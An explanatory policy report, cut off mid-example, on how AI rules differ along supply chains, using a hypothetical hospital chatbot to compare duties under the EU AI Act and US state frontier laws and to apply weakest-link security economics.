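# Regulatory fragmentation and safety practice across AI supply chains

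## AI supply chains and the ways rules differ along them

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that supply, build, adapt, distribute and deploy AI systems and their components. Most AI products now come from such a network. For example, a chip maker sells processors to a cloud firm, which rents computers to a model developer. Other companies gather and label the data, and further firms adapt the finished model and offer it to users. The law treats these organisations differently, and it also varies by country. Regulatory fragmentation refers to these differences in rules, or in their enforcement, between jurisdictions or between actors in one supply chain.

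Fragmentation could weaken safety if one organisation in the supply chain faces strict rules and another faces hardly any. A firm might move its riskier work to the loosely regulated organisation, or an attacker might get in through it, and the strict rules elsewhere would then improve safety less than they seem to. It is hard to say how often this happens, because rules differ almost everywhere, in every industry, and a difference on paper need not change what anyone does.

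### A hospital chatbot and its suppliers

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot from a small firm to answer patients' questions about symptoms, medicines and appointments. The firm cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so it starts with a big company's general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which can be adapted to many uses. It then fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on medical conversations. The big company trained the original model on computers rented from a cloud company, using data that contract workers in another country had sorted and labelled. In this supply chain, the big company is the developer, the small firm is the modifier and the hospital is the deployer.

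*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the invented example of an app that summarises doctors' visits. One organisation supplies the language model, and the app's maker fine-tunes it on data from two unrelated hospitals, which makes four participants, not counting suppliers of computing power. Similar products are already in use. In August 2026 the US hospital group Atlantic Health launched PatientGPT, a tool from the company K Health that gives patients personalised guidance inside the patient portal MyChart (Pennic, 2026, *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart*).

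Upstream means nearer to the source of a component, and downstream nearer to the final user. The cloud company is upstream of the developer, and the hospital is downstream of the small firm. These positions are relative, and one organisation can hold several. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts participants into six roles: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms, and users. A large cloud company may fill most of these roles at once.

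"Chain" is therefore a slightly misleading word. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, trace an application in which one provider hosts the AI service that the application calls, sells a different AI service to another cloud firm, and hosts the application itself. Similarly, the company that rented computers to the model's developer could also be running the hospital's chatbot. Data also travels back up the chain. Providers often use what their customers send them to improve the next version of a model, so a patient's question may end up shaping the product from which the chatbot came. Text that downstream products generate and publish can also return to the developer through new training data collected from the web. In such a loop, nobody is simply upstream or downstream of anybody else. The route can also change from one request to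 the next. For example, a question in Portuguese might pass through a translation company, while a question in English would not.

Fine-tuning also mixes the contributions of different suppliers. A mechanic can take a faulty brake out of a car and send it back to the manufacturer, but once the small firm has fine-tuned the model, there is no comparable way to separate the behaviour that came from the developer, the labelled data and the medical conversations. Hopkins and colleagues treat this lack of modularity as a reason why tracing failures and assigning liability is harder for AI than for many other products.

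### Mapping the network

Until recently, most writing about these networks relied on examples. The largest attempt to chart one, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026. The researchers ran automated Google searches on 36 large model developers for each month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read the pages and extracted ties between pairs of organisations, recording who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. The dataset covers over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. The researchers dropped organisations with fewer than three entries, which left 4,520 organisations and some 37,000 ties. They checked 50 random entries by hand. Forty-five were right on every point checked, one gave the wrong status for a deal, and the sources for the other four could no longer be checked.

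The network is concentrated. Among established ties between companies, the best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80%. Cen and colleagues also compute the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, by summing the squares of each company's share of all ties. One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same figure.

| Part of the network | Companies | Ties held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal-sized companies |
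|---|---|---|---|
| All ties between companies | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

The network of 3,677 companies is about as concentrated as a market of 51 equal-sized ones, and chips and computing are its most concentrated parts. The researchers conclude that concentration is rising, but the evidence is a little mixed. The share of the top tenth of companies fell during 2023 and has climbed since, but the equivalent number of equal-sized companies has also risen, which indicates less concentration. The whole network is probably growing, with the biggest companies adding ties faster than the small ones.

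Cen and colleagues looked for chokepoints, meaning organisations whose failure or refusal to supply would cut off many others. They grouped organisations that share many partners, then counted each one's partners outside its own group. Google has 574 such partners, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and NVIDIA 443. Within chips and computing, NVIDIA has 165, and the next company, AMD, has 48. These firms connect otherwise separate parts of the industry, but the count does not measure whether anyone could replace them. A company with hundreds of partners may have close substitutes, while the only maker of an essential machine would score low if it had three customers.

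Some of the financial ties in the data also form loops. In one, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which has committed to buying a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

The map has gaps that matter for the hospital chatbot. It is based on public, mostly English-language documents, so it leaves out private contracts, and press releases can overstate a deal. About 80% of the ties in the filtered data, counted month by month, rest on a single document. The search began with 36 large developers, so coverage is densest around them and some of the measured concentration comes from the search method. However, each tie counts the same whatever its value, and the researchers expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. A small chatbot firm that never announces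 its suppliers, or a labelling contractor bound by a confidentiality clause, would hardly appear on the map, and light regulation is most likely to go unnoticed at firms like these.

### The accountability horizon

The organisations inside the network have a similar difficulty. The hospital knows the small firm it signed a contract with, and may know whose general-purpose model that firm uses. It is unlikely to know who labelled the training data, in which country, or under what instructions. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which an actor cannot see along its own chain. They argue that an actor generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organisations deal with, but may have no way to learn about the rest. The limit also applies downstream, so the developer may not know that a hospital is offering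 its model to people with chest pain.

This is awkward for any law that asks a firm to assess and manage risk. A proper assessment requires knowing how the model was built and tested, which the developer knows, and where and on whom it is being used, which the hospital knows. Cobbe and colleagues infer that in many cases no actor can reliably assess the risks, and that risk management is arguably the wrong basis for regulating such systems. The second conclusion seems too quick, because a regulator can require firms to share information. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, recommends roughly this for the UK, arguing that downstream firms often need facts from upstream to meet their own legal duties. Cobbe and colleagues would reply that a data sheet about one component reveals little about how the components are connected.

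How much a duty to disclose would achieve depends on why the information is missing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may never reach the user. A supplier may keep it confidential, a supplier may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact and appear only in use. A duty to disclose can overcome confidentiality, but suppliers cannot disclose a risk that nobody has noticed. Such risks can arise from system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt and see only that one. The developer, the small firm and the hospital might each write sensible instructions that together make the chatbot play down a symptom, and none of them would see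 the full text.

Hopkins and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical hospital case in their analysis of stakeholders. A company updates the speech-to-text software that transcribes doctors' notes. The new version is better on average but worse at a few medical terms spoken with certain accents. The errors enter the patient records, and another company's model, which uses those records to estimate sepsis risk, becomes less accurate. Doctors respond more slowly to some patients in danger, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. The speech-to-text company may be unaware that it did any harm, and the sepsis product's maker may not know that company exists.

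Information can become less accurate as it passes along a supply chain, even when every firm is honest. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues prove a result about explanations of the kind a law might require when software rejects a job applicant. They assume that each firm can examine only its own model. The firm approximates that model's behaviour near the case in question by a linear function, then uses the chain rule of calculus to combine this with its supplier's explanation. Each approximation adds some error. For a straight chain of *d* models, the expected squared error in the final explanation can reach *C*^(*d*−1) times the error at the top of the chain, plus a further term, where *C* is a constant that depends on the models and on the noise in the estimates. If *C* is greater than one, this bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks,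 longer and wider chains also produced explanations that were further from the one a person with access to every model would give. These were toy networks on artificial data. The result matters most for products that pass a case through many separate models, and less for a chatbot that consists of one large model with a thin layer on top, which is a short chain.

Cobbe and colleagues discuss how firms could see further along the supply chain, through identity checks on the customers of AI services, like those that banks carry out, and technical tracking of data as it moves between firms. They doubt that either would be enough. Customer checks and monitoring of use reach only a step or two along the chain. European data protection law gives people the right to learn who has received their data, but a firm that does not know the recipients' names can give only the categories of recipient.

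### Three kinds of fragmentation

Rules can differ between jurisdictions. The workers who label data for the chatbot's model may have weaker labour protection than workers in the developer's own country, and the data they handle may fall under a laxer privacy law. Cobbe and colleagues say that cheap water and energy and loose planning rules similarly attract investment in data centres.

Rules can also differ between actors in one chain within a single country. Brown describes a British hospital that uses software to look for cancer in lung X-rays, with a voice-recognition model from another company built in. The medicines regulator assesses the diagnostic tool for safety, the data protection regulator deals with personal data, and the care regulator inspects the hospital. Their duties overlap, and the firms they regulate have very unequal resources. Legal labels may also not match who is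 in control. Under European data protection law, the customer of an AI service will usually be the "controller", with the main responsibility, and the provider a "processor" that acts on the customer's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues observe that in practice the provider designs the service and sets the terms, while the customer may be a small company that has no access to the model and little idea how it works.

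Enforcement can also differ from written law. Providers often claim in their contracts to be processors, a role with lighter duties, even where they use customers' data for their own purposes. The EU's highest court has held that the facts count for more than the contract, so the claim may well be legally wrong. It still stands until somebody sues or a regulator investigates. Enforcement can also vary by country under the same law. In a case that Brown recounts, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred the American maker of the chatbot Replika from processing the personal data of users in Italy, although the EU's data protection regulation applies in every member state.

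Rules can differ in all three ways for a single supplier. The labelling contractor works in another country, has different duties from the developer, and is hard for the developer's regulator to reach. Separating these differences matters mainly because they need different remedies. For example, if two countries adopted identical laws but only one employed inspectors, the contractor's position would hardly change.

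### When a difference becomes an exploitable gap

An exploitable gap is a difference in rules that leads to harm by letting a firm do less for safety or letting an attacker in. Showing that one exists requires evidence that the rules or their enforcement differ, that practice differs as a result, that someone uses the difference, and that harm follows.

When developers send data labelling abroad, the work falls under different rules. Practice may differ too, but the rules may not be the cause, since wages also differ and a developer trying to save money would perhaps send the work overseas even if the laws were identical. Cobbe and colleagues call such outsourcing regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that it falls under weaker rules while its substance stays the same. They name both costs and regulation as motives and do not try to separate them. Comparing statutes also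 cannot show whether anyone is harmed, which requires evidence about the workers or the chatbot's answers.

In the sepsis case, by contrast, patients are worse off, but the harm doesn't depend on a difference in rules. The update would do the same damage if both companies worked under the same law, because poor visibility is enough to cause it. It would become a case of an exploitable gap if, for example, the law required the sepsis company to test every update but let the speech-to-text company skip testing, and the speech-to-text company skipped it for that reason.

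Someone can exploit a difference in rules without knowing it exists. A firm that moves work to a country with laxer rules presumably knows it is taking advantage of the difference, but an attacker only needs to find a supplier whose security is weaker because no rule requires it to be better.

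## Which laws bind developers, modifiers and deployers

AI-specific laws differ widely in how much of the supply chain they cover. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on model developers, firms that build products on those models and organisations that use the products, although many of these duties have not started yet. California's and New York's laws on "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones, bind only developers. In the hospital example, the AI Act covers the big company, the small firm and the hospital, while California's frontier law covers only the big company.

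The AI Act has its own labels for these roles. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The Act treats a model separately from the systems built with it, so the big company is the provider of a general-purpose model, while the small firm is the provider of an AI system, the chatbot, even though it only adapted somebody else's model. The hospital is the deployer.

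### The EU's timetable

The Act's heaviest rules are for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Most of these were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Lawmakers had fast-tracked it to beat the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The dates below come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

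| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those developers, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without consent; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems launched before August 2026 |
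| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, for example in hiring or education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Lawmakers explain in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing systems made compliance harder than they had expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks the demands are right could also object to the delay, because these systems are already in use.

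If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged system for years after a public hospital's supplier has had to make the same product comply.

### Developers under the AI Act

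The Act's basic duties apply to general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOPs), according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, and the total roughly measures the computing used to train a model. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.

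This last duty is the Act's main answer to the accountability horizon, and it is fairly general. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives the example of a developer that has to document known biases in the training data but cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. Similarly, the big company can tell the small firm that its model sometimes invents facts, but not how often the finished chatbot will invent a drug dose.

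Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable or influential. For models in this class, the developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
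- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety and security chapter, while Meta declined, according to a summary by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The duties still apply to developers that don't sign. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes Commission guidelines that say these developers should explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information.

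Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties were already legally binding for the year before that, but the Commission could not issue fines.

### The open-source exemption

Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change, have lighter duties if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and share the model and they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. They need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream firms, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so developers of the largest open-weight models have the full set of duties.

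This makes some sense, because a firm can test an open-weight model as much as it likes. But the firm can't learn from the weights what the developer found in its own tests, or which failures the developer already knows about. If the small firm built its chatbot on an open-weight model below the threshold, it would have less right to that information than if it had bought access to a closed model.

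As an exception, providers of high-risk systems must have written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access. The Act exempts most open-source suppliers from this requirement but expressly keeps it for those supplying general-purpose models. It is unclear how a firm that only downloaded a model's weights would get the developer to sign such an agreement.

A separate exemption takes finished AI systems under open-source licences outside the Act unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules. People using an open-source chatbot would therefore still have to be told that they are talking to a machine.

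### Frontier laws in US states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds and take effect on 1 January 2027. The White House wants a federal law to override such state laws. The table draws on METR's summary.

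| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for most duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
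| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when life is in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million for each violation, so its own commitments become binding. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. New York requires a more detailed framework. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, but METR points out that the auditor checks whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

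Developers below the revenue line still have to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote covers only large developers. A start-up that trained an enormous model with investors' money would apparently not face that fine if it failed to report an incident.

The laws differ in both their reporting deadlines and what counts as an incident. New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days. Under the EU code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, ten days to report a death, and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In California, unauthorised access to the weights is reportable if it leads to death or injury. A developer whose model was stolen, with nobody yet hurt, would therefore have to tell the EU within five days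 but might never have to tell California. Under the state laws, developers must also plan for severe risks, which start at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

California is stricter than the AI Act about models that developers use internally. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from these models. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although developers of systemic-risk models must still assess risks that arise from development.

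The number of models each threshold covers is hard to determine. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that only OpenAI and xAI would meet the tests for California's heavier duties. That conclusion is probably too narrow, because the count relies on outside estimates of training compute, and METR lists Google and Anthropic among the companies these laws govern.

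A compute threshold can also miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024. A draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose rules for smaller developers if they turned out to pose catastrophic risks, but lawmakers dropped this provision. The EU's approach is more flexible because the Commission can designate smaller models, though it has to notice them first.

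### When a modifier takes over the developer's duties

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm or organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

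A modification is "substantial" if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment of the system and it either affects compliance with the rules or changes the system's purpose. Routine retraining that the provider described in advance would not count.

Suppose the small firm sells its chatbot only for booking appointments, and the hospital changes the instructions so that the chatbot also advises on symptoms. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the hospital becomes its provider. The small firm is no longer the provider of that system, but it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the hospital access for testing.

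The small firm can avoid this duty to help by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. That seems fair to a seller whose customer ignores the warning, but any careful seller has a reason to include one in its terms. A customer who ignores it then takes on a provider's duties with no right to the information needed to carry them out. Article 25 also protects trade secrets, so even a seller that has to help could dispute how much it must reveal.

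Article 25 applies to systems. According to CSIS, firms that retrain a general-purpose model have separate, light transparency duties. The US state laws have no equivalent for modifiers, although earlier drafts did. SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuned models if the fine-tuning took at least 10^25 operations and cost at least $10 million. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, if the computing used to train them cost at least $5 million. Neither provision became law, and neither would have covered the hospital's supplier, whose fine-tuning might cost a few thousand dollars.

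### Deployers

Once the high-risk rules start, a deployer of a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and watch for problems. If it has reason to think the system endangers people, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services will also have to assess the effect of many stand-alone high-risk systems on people's fundamental rights before first using them.

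Until then the Act requires little of most deployers. They must avoid the banned uses, label deepfakes and some published text, and take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty the Omnibus softened. The state frontier laws don't bind deployers.

In the UK, by contrast, AI users face duties mainly through the regulators of particular activities, such as finance, data protection and online platforms. As a result, the developer can fall outside the regulators' powers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives the example of Ofcom, the communications regulator, which could investigate whether the platform X had dealt with the risk of users encountering illegal AI-generated images, but not the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service.

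### Firms outside the EU

The EU AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers based outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. For example, the Act applies to an American company that runs its software only in Texas but uses it to diagnose X-rays sent by a clinic in Lyon.

Laws are harder to enforce against developers abroad, so a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before releasing a general-purpose model there. Regulators can deal with this representative in place of the developer. The representative must keep the technical documentation available for ten years. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Non-EU providers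 of high-risk systems will need a similar representative.

Developers of open-weight models without systemic risk do not need a representative in the EU. A foreign group that posts a medium-sized model online may therefore have to meet EU requirements for a copyright policy and a summary of its training data without having an EU address where a regulator could write to it.

Governments may also object when another country regulates their companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that regulators can work with their counterparts in the supplier's home country, but this depends on the home country having similar rules. Where it doesn't, the regulator may have to choose between a diplomatic dispute and leaving the supplier alone. The fines discussed here go to public authorities, so an injured patient who wants compensation from a foreign developer needs to bring a separate legal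 claim.

### The hospital chatbot in France and California

Suppose the big company is American, trained its model with more than 10^26 operations and earns billions of dollars a year. The small firm sells the same chatbot to one hospital in France and another in California.

| | France, December 2026 | France, from August 2028, if the chatbot is high-risk | California, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
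| Big company | Full duties for a systemic-risk model | The same, plus a written agreement with the small firm | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports |
| Small firm | Tell patients that they are talking to a machine; mark the chatbot's output as artificial | Full duties of a high-risk provider | None |
| Hospital | Support staff in understanding AI | Oversight, monitoring, logs, duty to stop using a dangerous system | None |

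Both hospitals also have to obey ordinary health and privacy law, which may include AI rules of its own.

Whether the French chatbot is high-risk depends partly on what the small firm says it is for. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. Under the Omnibus, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. According to the preamble, software meant only for user assistance or convenience does not qualify. A tool for booking appointments would almost certainly fall outside the high-risk rules, while one that tells patients whether their chest pain needs an ambulance might well fall within them. Both tools could use the same underlying model, and the firm has a clear incentive to understate what its product is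 for.

Suppose the chatbot tells a patient in France that the chest pain is harmless, and the patient dies. If the big company has signed the EU code, it would probably have to report the death to the AI Office within ten days. But the company may not know that the hospital exists. The code requires it to tell downstream users how to report incidents, which helps only if someone reports them. The hospital is much more likely to find out about the death, but its own duty under the AI Act to report such a death starts in August 2028 at the earliest. Until then, the Act's reporting duty falls on the big company.

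In California, the big company would probably not have to report the same death under SB 53, because poor medical advice to one patient is neither a loss of control over the model nor one of the catastrophic risks the law covers.

Enforcement would differ too, even within France. The AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority would supervise the small firm's chatbot. If the big company had built a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office would generally supervise that chatbot too. For breaking the transparency rules, a large company can be fined up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a small company the limit is the lower of the two, which is €60,000 for a firm with €2 million in turnover. Each member state decides how far it can fine public bodies, so a public hospital might face a smaller fine than a private one, or none.

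### Who has hardly any duties

#### Cloud firms

A company that only rents out computers has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, but the bill was vetoed. EU legislators never seriously considered extending duties to compute providers, according to CSIS. The AI Act affects them mostly through their customers. For example, a developer that must protect the physical infrastructure of a systemic-risk model will need its cloud firm's cooperation. A cloud company that sells its own models or AI systems has the same duties as any other provider.

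The UK has a more direct route, though only in finance. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, rehearse its response to incidents and undergo an annual review by regulators. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reports that the first designations of major AI providers were expected by the end of 2026. These duties concern whether the service stays available, so a supplier could meet them all while its model gives bad advice.

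#### Data suppliers

The AI Act defines no separate role for the contractor that labels data for the chatbot's model. The developer must publish a summary of its training data, but this requirement places no duty on whoever collected or labelled the data. Privacy law still applies to personal data.

Article 25 might bind more companies once the high-risk rules start. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for it, which could include labelled data or cloud services. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule, but they apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not include ordinary suppliers. On a literal reading, a regulator could fine the small firm for lacking an agreement with a labelling company, but not the labelling company for refusing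 to sign one. A court might read the provision more broadly.

#### Model hubs

Platforms such as Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets, seem to have very light AI-specific duties unless they develop models themselves. The Act's duties for distributors apply to those who make an AI *system* available, and these platforms mainly host models. Even for systems, the duties cover only high-risk ones and consist mostly of checking that the paperwork is in order. The Act also leaves in place the EU's existing limits on the liability of online intermediaries. The US frontier laws bind only developers.

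#### Small modifiers

California regulates the small firm lightly, and the EU regulates it moderately. Its EU duties depend largely on whether it sells a product. If it puts a chatbot on the EU market under its own name, it is a provider and the transparency rules apply. If it only fine-tunes a model and uploads the result to a hub, it probably has only the light duties for modified models, and the open-source exemption may remove some of those.

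These actors' safety practice therefore depends on contracts, reputation and general law much more than on AI-specific rules. This does not show that they are unsafe. A large cloud company has commercial reasons to protect its data centres, and a bank may set strict contract terms for a labelling company it uses.

### Should the user answer for upstream risks?

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that most regulation puts the risk of failure on the regulated organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, although many of the risks come from further up the supply chain. These organisations can use contracts to make suppliers share what they know, but only if they know what to ask for. They may therefore be liable for failures they could neither foresee nor prevent.

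Overlapping laws add to firms' compliance work. A European bank that uses AI to score borrowers has to comply with data protection law, consumer credit law, equality law and financial regulation as well as the AI Act. If the bank finds bias while monitoring for one regulator, the finding can become evidence that it breached several other laws. The paper suggests that this gives firms a reason to monitor as little as possible, so that they can plead ignorance.

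There is also a good case for holding the user responsible. The hospital decides whether to use a chatbot, for which patients, and with how much supervision. It also knows most about the setting where harm would occur. If it could blame the supplier's software for every failure, it would have less reason to choose carefully. The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence after an automated scoring system had wrongly marked thousands of people from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that a poorly understood model was the cause. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument, because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for what it does with the output.

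Rules for users can also affect their suppliers. British financial firms that outsource their computing must make sure that suppliers disclose important problems, cooperate with regulators and allow inspections. Cloud companies, which the regulator did not directly control, responded by offering special terms for financial customers. This worked for banks, which are large customers with similar needs. A single hospital negotiating with one of the world's biggest AI companies would have much less bargaining power, and AI suppliers may resist making promises about system behaviour they cannot predict.

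The complaint that laws overload users applies most to sector rules, such as those in British finance, which were written for organisations that control their own tools. It hardly applies to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which place all their duties on the developer. The AI Act is somewhere in between, and its developer duties took effect first. But those duties mostly concern very large risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and few would require a developer to check whether its model gives sound advice about chest pain. The small firm and the hospital still bear that risk, and the AI Act's rules for it will not apply for more than a year and a half.

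## When the weakest link decides security, and when it does not

The cloud firm behind the hospital's chatbot has hardly any AI-specific duties, and in California the small firm that sells the chatbot has none under the frontier law. Whether this makes patients less safe depends on how the firms' efforts combine. If a thief can copy patients' conversations from any firm that stores them, the conversations are only as secure as the most careless firm keeps them. But one careful firm may be enough to catch bad advice from the chatbot if several firms check it before a patient sees it.

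### Three ways that efforts combine

Economists studied these cases as a problem of public goods, such as flood defences, which protect everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists usually took the amount of a public good to be the sum of people's contributions, when it can also be the smallest contribution or the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* actors, the effort *F* that counts is:

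- total effort: *F* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- weakest link: *F* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- best shot: *F* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Varian compares three ways that security can depend on individual effort to the defences of a city. In the total-effort case, the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of all its builders. In the weakest-link case, the wall is uneven, and the city's security depends on its lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls, and its security depends only on the highest.

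The system works with probability *P*(*F*), which rises with effort *F* at a diminishing rate. Each actor gains *v* if the system works and bears a cost *c* for each unit of its own effort *x*, so its expected payoff is *vP*(*F*) − *cx*. Left alone, it adds effort until the benefit of another unit equals its cost, *vP*′(*F*) = *c*. An actor with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, *v*/*c*, therefore wants more security.

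In the weakest-link case, an actor gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful one. The others therefore match the effort of the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, and that actor sets the reliability of the whole system. Any lower common level of effort, including zero, is also stable, because nobody benefits from raising their effort alone. Varian treats the highest of these levels as the likely outcome, since every actor prefers it. When reliability depends on the actors' total effort, the actor with the highest ratio makes all the effort and the rest free-ride.

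In one way, cooperation is easiest in the weakest-link case, because an actor that slacks off immediately lowers its own protection and so gains nothing by free riding. Hirshleifer found that, compared with the total-effort case, the shortage of a public good tends to be much milder here and worse in the best-shot case. Varian finds that identical actors in the weakest-link case choose the socially best level of effort on their own, however many there are.

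When actors' costs differ, adding actors tends to lower reliability if it depends on the weakest link, because each newcomer might be the new weakest link. If reliability depends on total effort, adding actors tends to raise it, because a newcomer might be the new best contributor.

It also helps if actors can see what the others do. Varian shows that when they move in turn, the weakest-link game has only one outcome, the highest of the stable levels. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports that laboratory experiments strongly confirmed the predictions for all three cases when people moved in turn. When people chose at the same time, they got only part of the way to the ideal. Firms in an AI supply chain are often closer to choosing at the same time, because they can't see how careful their suppliers' suppliers are.

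### Three firms and a leak

Suppose the big company, the cloud firm and the small firm each store the patients' conversations, and a leak from any of them exposes everyone. Each firm values a year without a leak at 10. A unit of effort costs the big company 1, the cloud firm 2 and the small firm 5, perhaps because it has no security staff and has to hire consultants. The probability of a year without a leak is 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the lowest effort among the three.

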